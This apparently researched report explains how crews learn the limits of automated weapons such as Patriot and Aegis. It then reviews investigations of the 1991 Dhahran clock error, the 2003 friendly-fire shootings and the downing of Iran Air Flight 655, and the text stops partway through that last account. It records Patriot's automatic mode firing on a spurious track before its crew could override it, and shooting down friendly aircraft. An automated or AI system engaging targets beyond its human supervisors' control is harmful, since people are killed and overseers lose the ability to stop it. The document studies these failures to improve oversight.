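# How operators learn the limits of automated weapon systems, and how weapon reviews and testing address them

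## What operators and commanders need to know about an automated weapon

An automated weapon system uses programmed or learned rules to carry out some or all of the steps of detecting, classifying and engaging targets. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a forerunner, the American air defence network SAGE of the late 1950s, which combined reports from many radars and showed its operators which defences could reach an approaching aircraft. Later systems also automated the launch. Militaries automated air and missile defence early because the targets arrive fast, and sometimes many at once.

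Every automated weapon has limits, meaning conditions in which it fails or performs worse than its users expect. Operators and the commanders who decide where to deploy the weapon need to know these limits beforehand, because an engagement leaves little time to discover them. Much of this knowledge starts with the engineers who wrote the software and the testers who tried out the weapon.

Much of the public record on this problem concerns one weapon, the Patriot, which the US Army first fielded in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to intercept missiles. Eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's online reference page *Patriot*. A typical battery has a radar, a control station where the crew sits, several launchers, and vehicles for power and support. A 1987 US Army manual describes Patriot as the first fully automated, software-driven weapon in American air defence artillery.

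### One engagement, from radar to missile

An engagement begins with the radar, a phased array that steers its beam electronically. According to a U.S. Army air defence handbook, it searches the sky, detects and follows objects, helps to classify and identify them, and later guides the missile. For each object the radar detects, the system opens a track, a record of the object's position, movement and assigned identity. The crew then works with the track and rarely with the object itself, which may be far out of sight. If radio interference produces a track where nothing is flying, the later steps can run as they would for a real missile.

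The system then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Identification is the separate task of determining whose object it is. The best-known tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery transmits a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. IFF is therefore only one component of identification on Patriot and on Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes how crews combine IFF with other techniques. If an aircraft remains unknown,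 a Patriot crew can look up its flight history or draw on outside sources such as radar aircraft, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

Next the software works out which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them, then shows the operators the result. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 U.S. Army field manual, explains that what happens next depends on the firing mode. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The MIT slides call these management by consent and management by exception. If the crew is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the system will therefore fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

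The missile flies towards an intercept point that the system calculated before launch. The battery can correct the missile's course by radio, and the missile's own radar takes over close to the target, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

A person can therefore intervene at several points, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) sets out in a table. While the radar classifies an object, people can add outside information about what is flying in the area. They apply the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire. They authorise the shot in semi-automatic mode or halt it in automatic mode, and in either mode they can abort a missile in flight. But Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for about 35 years, considers automatic mode close to all-or-nothing. Once a crew has selected it, they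 have few ways to influence the process short of stopping it.

Crews accept that loss of control because they have little time to act. According to the MIT slides, one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, has a flight time of three to four minutes. The crew has only part of that, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must still reach it. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for a person to handle manually, and a mass attack could overwhelm any crew that tried.

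The 1987 manual lists an automatic or semi-automatic mode for engagement and, separately, an automatic or manual mode for identification. An officer who hears "Patriot is in automatic" over the radio may therefore need to ask which setting it refers to.

Patriot's automatic mode also makes it part of the debate about autonomous weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition, which includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can still intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly how Patriot works in semi-automatic mode.

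Usage outside the directive is less settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in current Pentagon policy. A United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems in 2026. It is close to the American definition but covers only weapons that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this limit hardly narrows the definition, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

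### Brittleness, supervision and trust

Engineers call an automated system brittle when it tends to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations. Patriot's automatic mode was brittle because its rules came from a weapon with a different job. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted them from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify an object. In its first guidance for Patriot, the Army told units not to use automatic mode at all, and it changed this only when Patriot was used against ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

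In automatic mode the operator exercises supervisory control, which means watching the machine run a process and stepping in when something goes wrong. Hawley argues that people are very poor at this, although it sounds easier than manual control. Attention fades over long watches in which nothing happens, and an operator who has lost track of events must work out what is happening before judging whether to stop a launch. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew adds so little that the weapon is, in effect, fully automated.

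NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised US military targeting doctrine that anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Supervisors also face automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. Hawley uses a related term, "automation misuse". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot after it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A long run of success encourages the same habit even without such training. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study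 for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice when they need to take over.

An operator who is suspicious of the system in general, and second-guesses every engagement during a mass missile attack, may let some of the missiles through. Operators need calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. A Patriot crew with calibrated trust might let the software engage a salvo of ballistic missiles without intervening, but check it closely when a single odd track appears on a route that friendly aircraft use.

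### Four things a user may not know

Nobody can adjust trust in this way without information. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that placing a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risk. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, include information in their definition of control, under which operators must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that they are acting lawfully. Operators may lack at least four kinds of information about the weapon.

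A user may not know which targets the system can generally hit, at what range, and how often. Even people close to Patriot have disagreed widely about what it can do. The MIT slides quote one Patriot officer as saying that it "can shoot down anything that flies", and also cite MIT professor Theodore Postol's estimate that its intercept rate was possibly zero.

Operators and commanders need to know what makes a weapon perform worse, as well as its average performance. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, decoys, degraded communications, coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. For an air defence crew, the list would also include radar interference and many friendly aircraft in the area. A crew could know the exact success rate from trials without knowing that no friendly aircraft were flying during them.

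Operators and commanders also need to know which mode the system is in at any given moment. Hawley recounts that in one of the 2003 shootings, the officer in charge at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, either not knowing or not remembering that they were in automatic mode, where that order was effectively an order to fire. An officer who fully understood Patriot's general capabilities could still have made this mistake.

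Last, a user may not know whether all the parts are working. Patriot's software detects failures in the battery's own equipment, but it has no comparable way to detect failures in equipment elsewhere, such as the transponder in an approaching friendly aircraft. Those failures can matter just as much.

The four gaps need different remedies. A well-designed screen can show the current mode and any failed component, and the directive requires interfaces to give "transparent feedback on system status". Manuals and briefings need to explain the system's general capability. The conditions that degrade performance are the hardest to convey. Puscas reports a recommendation that interfaces should also show operators when a system is near the boundary of what it can handle. The software would first have to detect that boundary, but a brittle system often fails because nothing in its rules marks the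 situation as unusual. Crews therefore depend mostly on testers' findings and what trainers passed on to recognize these conditions.

### From engineer to commander

No single person holds all of this knowledge. In outline, it should travel as follows.

| Who | What they know best | How others should learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The software's rules and the conditions they designed for | Specifications, technical manuals, the display itself |
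| Testers | How the system performed in trials, and where it failed | Test reports |
| Legal reviewers | The circumstances in which the weapon's use is lawful | Conditions of use |
| Trainers | What crews find hard to learn | Courses, drills, simulator sessions |
| Crews | How the system behaves in service, its present mode and faults | Reports up the chain of command |
| Commanders | The mission, the threat and the friendly aircraft nearby | Rules of engagement, orders on firing modes |

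Testing comes in two main forms. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, testers check whether typical users can do their mission with the system in realistic conditions, so they are more likely to find limits that arise from how the crew and the machine work together. In a legal review, a state examines whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews.

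Before the US military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that operators and commanders have, and use, training and doctrine to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon directive that sets this rule exempts some weapons from the senior review, among them supervised systems that defend manned installations against sudden or mass attack, which can include air defences like Patriot. The military services must still give operators and commanders the same understanding of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including the exempt ones, and certify that operators have been trained. These rules may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according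 to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The knowledge meant for operators and commanders is scattered across several documents. The U.S. Army wrote its 1997 Patriot manual for readers from battalion commanders down to the tactical control officers at the console, but put tactics and techniques in a companion volume and the data on what Patriot can do in a separate classified one. A U.S. Army reference list also includes separate drill books for the control station and radar, for the launchers, and for reloading, so an officer could master the drills without opening the volume on capabilities.

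Hawley criticises weapons programmes for running from requirements to development, testing and field use like an "irreversible waterfall", with information passing only from earlier stages to later ones. Most serious evaluation comes near the end, when there is seldom time or money to redesign anything. Yet crews often discover limits that the developers did not foresee, and Hawley thinks the first users of any automated system should expect to spend time finding out what it can really do. The 2023 directive provides for some feedback by calling for monitoring after fielding to catch changes in design or surroundings that need new tests.

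### The evidence

Evidence on how well this works comes from accident investigations, comparisons of organisations, experiments and training studies, the statistics of testing, test records, legal reviews, and procurement and diplomatic documents. Much of the most useful material is secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot review, and DOT&E put the details of Patriot's 2004 and 2005 intercept tests in a classified report. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through review under its directive. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on summaries, inquiries into widely publicised accidents, and insiders' accounts. One such insider, Hawley, is not a neutral witness, because he had argued against relying on automatic mode for years before the 2003 shootings.

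## Investigations of the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. In both wars, others in the coalition's forces had already noticed the kinds of faults involved, but the Patriot crews knew little about them.

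### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people. The attack wounded another 97, and no Patriot fired as the missile came down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The most detailed public explanation is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, wrote for a House subcommittee. GAO staff checked the Army's explanation by examining the tracking programs, down to selected machine instructions.

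Alpha Battery, which protected the Dhahran air base, depended on a function called the range gate. When the radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be a moment later and processes only the radar returns from an area around that point. If an object appears in that area, the software treats it as a Scud and continues towards an engagement. If the area is in the wrong place, the software filters out the real missile.

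The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count to seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 95 billionths of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the errors added up to 0.34 seconds.

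GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent or more, which takes about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. The distances assume a target flying at roughly 2,000 metres per second. GAO also gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would reduce the final shift to some 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track the missile. GAO does not explain why the clock error failed to cancel out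 when the software compared two readings taken moments apart, since both would carry almost the same error.

Patriot's designers had little reason to worry about this error. They built the system for use in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected a battery to run for only a few hours before it moved. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and waited for missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. Both changes made the error worse, because it grows with the target's speed and the system's running time.

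### A warning without a number

The evidence of the drift came from Israel, where commanders used data recorders on the Patriots they controlled. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to use the portable ones they had because they believed a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running.

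Army officials could have calculated a safe limit on running time from the Israeli data, because the shift grows in proportion to running time. A gate that moves 20 per cent in eight hours moves 50 per cent in twenty. According to GAO, the officials did not make this calculation. They considered the Israeli experience untypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They did confirm the loss of accuracy, and on 16 February they released software that corrected it.

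On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. Officials did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". They later told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail to track targets, so they had seen no need for more detailed guidance.

A crew could do very little with such a warning. Soldiers who had trained to move every few hours might have taken "very long" to mean half a day, while those who had sat in one place for weeks might have taken it to mean a week. They needed to be told what to do and how often, such as to restart the system every eight hours. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Alpha Battery must have begun its run by about 21 February, the day of the message, so a clear instruction could still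 have reached the crew in time.

The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack and ten days after its release. Army officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. The office could have sent operators a limit on how long the system should run without a restart soon after the Israeli data arrived, since this required no transport.

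GAO's findings on the software are well supported, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts. GAO had less evidence about the crew. Its staff interviewed officials in Huntsville and Washington, and the report does not establish whether anyone at Alpha Battery read the message or how they understood it.

### From Safeguard to the skies over Iraq

The Army's lessons from 1991 already included two problems that mattered in 2003. ARCENT's *Operation Desert Storm Task Organization* (1996), a declassified document from the Army's command in the Gulf, contains a review by an air defence brigade. The brigade concluded that the sources of Patriot's false targets needed further research, and that crews needed a way to record and replay their missions. It also reported that Patriot had intercepted 35 of the 36 eligible Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia. According to UPI (2003), the Pentagon later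 lowered its figures to 70 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent for Israel, and GAO put the rate at about 9 per cent.

Hawley believes the apparent success made the Army complacent and led it to put unwarranted trust in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

Hawley traces the trouble further back, to Safeguard, the nuclear-era missile defence that supplied the logic of Patriot's automatic mode. A person gave Safeguard the go-ahead, and the computer then largely fought the battle alone. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly craft would have been in the way, and commanders under nuclear attack would have accepted a very high risk of error. Patriot received the mode because it was available and the Army could imagine Cold War situations where it might be useful.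 Studies that Hawley took part in before Patriot was fielded supported the argument that automatic mode did not suit engagements with aircraft, but others in the Army wanted to make it the preferred mode.

In 2003, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they operated among many friendly ones. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

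No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, and UPI reported that Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, asked why Patriot crews were targeting any aircraft. Part of the reason is that the software had classified the track as a missile in both shootings, so the crews did not think they were targeting aircraft.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began to descend, a Patriot system tracked it and displayed it to the battery's crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

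The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, whose board found eight contributory factors, beginning with the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The programmers had based the definition on the many types available worldwide, which made it broad enough to include a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It is unclear how many users understood such settings. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on lessons from the war, notes the problem that people knew very little about the data used to initialise Patriot, or how those data affected the air battle.

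Identification then failed on both the aircraft and the battery. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted form of IFF, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board suspected that the codes were missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Until it arrived, the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.

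In the Tornado, the Mode 4 IFF transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right positions. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but only a crew that knew about the fault could have used them.

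*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, reanalyses the published findings using a method for finding missing controls across a whole organisation rather than a single broken part or culpable operator. McCarthy notes that without a data link, the battery had neither Mode 1 codes nor information from outside sources such as radar aircraft. This left Mode 4 as its only means of identifying an aircraft, and Mode 4 failed. The thesis adds no new testimony, but it shows how a late shipment of radio equipment left the battery with no backup for a transponder that nobody knew was broken.

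Investigators disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British board estimated about one minute, and thought the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited for the aircraft's path to change. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure from different starting points, but neither source explains the difference. A minute would have given the crew time to check the track again, although they had been trained to engage early, while 10 seconds would have left almost no time to wait if the missile had been real.

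The American and British findings also differ in emphasis. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that a failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found no negligence by the crew. The British board accepted that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch, but five of its eight factors concerned Patriot's software, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. Planners had also set the return route without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

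### The F-16

A few days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions only that the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile site. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* adds that nobody was hurt, and UPI reported that the attack disabled the system.

Press accounts from 2003 give a possible reason for the pilot's mistake. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the battery's crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy and targeted it. UPI, citing the Washington Post, adds that the crew were sheltering from artillery. If this is right, nobody was at the console to correct the identification, and the pilot had only seconds to work out whose radar was tracking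 the aircraft. Neither report explains why the battery did not launch. Both appeared before the investigations ended, so this account is less certain than the one of the Tornado.

### Missiles that did not exist

Patriot screens had been showing false missiles since before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, the television reporter Riggs (2004) describes an incident that a news team saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers in the command post were watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

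One of the battalion's officers wrote daily reports about the false tracks and said the reports went to higher command. Raytheon's on-site trainer tried to reproduce the tracks on the system for practice but could not. The soldiers therefore had to learn to tell false missiles from real ones during operations.

A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army briefing quoted by Riggs, which the Army had posted online by mistake, nobody shared this with the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's information paper confirms more generally that units in different parts of the theatre did not tell one another about the anomalies they had seen. Many units in 2003 seem not to have received even a vague warning like the one the Project Office sent out in 1991.

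Automatic mode made false tracks more dangerous. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), an article on Military.com, quotes battle logs that Riggs had obtained. About 12 hours before the loss of the Tornado, one battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and launched a missile before the crew could override the system. The missile hit no friendly aircraft.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The loss of the Tornado led to changes. A British commander told aircrews that the Americans had revised Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was no danger of another accident, UPI reported. According to Hawley, commanders also had batteries put their launchers in standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, ready for ballistic missiles, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave officers time for a second look. It also meant that the ordinary command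 to return a launcher to ready would fire it if the system was in automatic mode and a hostile track was on the screen.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, south of Baghdad, when Patriot's screens falsely showed a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command centre the tactical director, the officer in charge of the air battle, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker, which found one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

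The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a different version of events, from an official summary released by Central Command. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

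In this version the officers decided to fire, while in Hawley's version they did not intend to fire yet. Riggs's 2004 report supports Hawley. Unnamed Army sources told Riggs that an officer in the command centre had ordered the battery to bring its launchers up, which led to an automated launch of two missiles. The same sources wrongly told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile. Hawley's accounts are inconsistent about dates. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that keeping launchers in standby became standard in some units after both shootings, which would be too late for the practice to explain the second.

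Even so, two accounts published 13 years apart agree on the decisive order. Central Command's summary may have treated it as an order to launch because it had that effect. Whether the officer intended a launch affects what the Army needed to fix. Better identification would help officers who meant to fire at a missile, but an officer who misunderstood the firing mode needed a display or procedure that made the mode obvious.

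### Why the screens showed a missile

According to the Washington Post, Central Command's summary does not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* proposes that pulses from one radar may have produced false targets on another. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft, a pulse from one can bounce off the aircraft and reach the other slightly late. The second radar then registers a false target farther away than the aircraft. In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres. Because the radar assumes that the pulse has travelled out and back, the false target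 appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain heights and distances between radars, its apparent altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol, a longstanding critic of Patriot, calls this theory a guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries stood. Hawley writes that the F/A-18 was in the wrong place at the wrong time, but if Postol is right, bad luck played a smaller part, because the aircraft itself produced the false missile track. Reports from neighbouring batteries would also be poor confirmation of each other, because their radars could be causing each other's false tracks.

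Better records might have settled the question. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and soldiers had often complained of breakdowns and scarce spares. Twelve years earlier, the Army brigade had asked for a way to record and replay missions.

The crew's one way to check the track was to press a tab that showed whether an object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. At the battery that fired, according to Riggs's sources, the missiles launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the second F/A-18 change to a ballistic missile on their screen and received orders to launch. They had more time because they were farther away, and their officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot down White's aircraft showed 15 missiles at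 once, which were probably friendly aircraft, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

A Defense Science Board task force, which had wider access than any reporter, heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command and Raytheon between August 2003 and June 2004. It judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, but wrote in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly fire incidents.

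The task force found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the task force remained "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. Reports from earlier Patriot tests also contained warnings. An Army lessons briefing described by Government Executive included the same finding and reported that aircraft transponders had jammed in exercises because too many units were querying them at once. IFF failure explains the loss of the Tornado better than the loss of the F/A-18. If the second accident began with a false track, there was no aircraft at the displayed position to answer a query, so even a perfect transponder might not have prevented it.

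The task force also criticised a common assumption that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships routinely share what they detect. The communication links and the means of matching one radar's tracks with another's were missing, so a battery could be "very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was almost literally alone. But at Karbala, two batteries and a command centre were in contact, and sharing information made them more confident in a false conclusion. Better links would help only if they brought in sources without the same error, such as a radar of a different type.

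Finally, the task force thought the way the Army operated Patriot was a poor match for the war. The procedures were largely automatic and crews trusted the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. The task force recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Over 41,000 sorties, those two losses are about one in 20,000. The first figure matters more to an officer deciding whether to believe a hostile track, and the second to a pilot planning a flight. The count of 11 may also be too low. It covers nine ballistic missiles and two aircraft, so it leaves out the missile fired at a false track before the Tornado was shot down. One of the task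 force's briefings covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys, although a single engagement can involve more than one.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to give approval, so the rule effectively disabled Patriot. By chance, no more missiles came. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It does what standby was supposed to do, without the risk that an order to go to "ready" will unintentionally cause the system to fire.

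### The dispute over the reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for not stopping the engagement. The board believed that enough evidence was available after the launch to justify aborting the missile. The board's reports are classified, and the public knows of this finding through Hawley, who disagrees with it.

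Hawley calls the finding hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. The crews had done what their training and their commanders encouraged. The battery to the south can be evidence for either side, because its officers found reason to doubt the track, so the information existed, but they had longer to look for it. According to UPI, White radioed that two missiles had launched and was dead six seconds later. The officer probably had little more time than that to notice the launch, realise it was a mistake and abort the missiles.

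The board's criticisms also went well beyond one officer. Hawley's 2007 report quotes phrases from the classified findings, including "blind faith in technology" and one describing the system as too lethal for crews with such limited training. Some writers go further and blame the accidents on how the Army bought and developed Patriot.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. He recalls that a technical specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Army Research Laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the accidents, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely the 1992 version matched the accidents.

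Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would face discipline over the F/A-18. The board's recommended reprimand had apparently come to nothing.

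## Investigations of mistaken shootings by warships, 1988 and 2024

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's data recorders were working, unlike any of the Patriot battalion's at Karbala in 2003, where accounts still differ on whether the officer meant to fire. The Navy investigated this shooting and a later one, in December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both ships used Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. In both cases the crew misidentified the aircraft, and the captain then decided to fire.

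The loss of Flight 655, a scheduled civilian flight, is relevant because the ship's computers held correct data on the aircraft while the crew believed something else, and investigators could compare the two almost second by second. It was not friendly fire, which means a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

### Flight 655 on the tapes

That morning the Vincennes and a frigate were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with Iran's air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner's normal route took it towards the two ships. The cruiser's radar detected it at once, and about seven minutes later two missiles hit it.

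Central Command appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Virginia used the ship's tapes to reconstruct the flight and many of the buttons the operators had pressed. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compares their results with the crew's testimony and reports:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
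|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not determine it | An Iranian F-14 |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, as well as Mode 3 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Off the usual line, moving into an attack position |

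The airliner's true speed and route would not have shown the crew whether it was civilian or military, because Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, much like a climbing Airbus, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civilian airways. The IFF reply and the altitude had more influence on what the crew believed.

### A code from the airfield

Any aircraft can reply in IFF Mode 3, but only military aircraft use Mode 2. About three minutes after take-off, an operator at a separate IFF panel saw a Mode 2 reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on one of the large screens.

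Like Patriot's radar, the panel had a range gate and accepted replies only from inside it. When an operator selected a track, the gate was set at the aircraft's current position, and the operator had to move it by hand as the aircraft flew on. Fogarty found that the operator had selected Flight 655 as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate therefore remained near Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft were parked. Atmospheric conditions that morning bent radio signals along the sea surface and carried them unusually far, so a reply from a parked aircraft could have reached the ship and appeared on the panel as if it came from the airliner.

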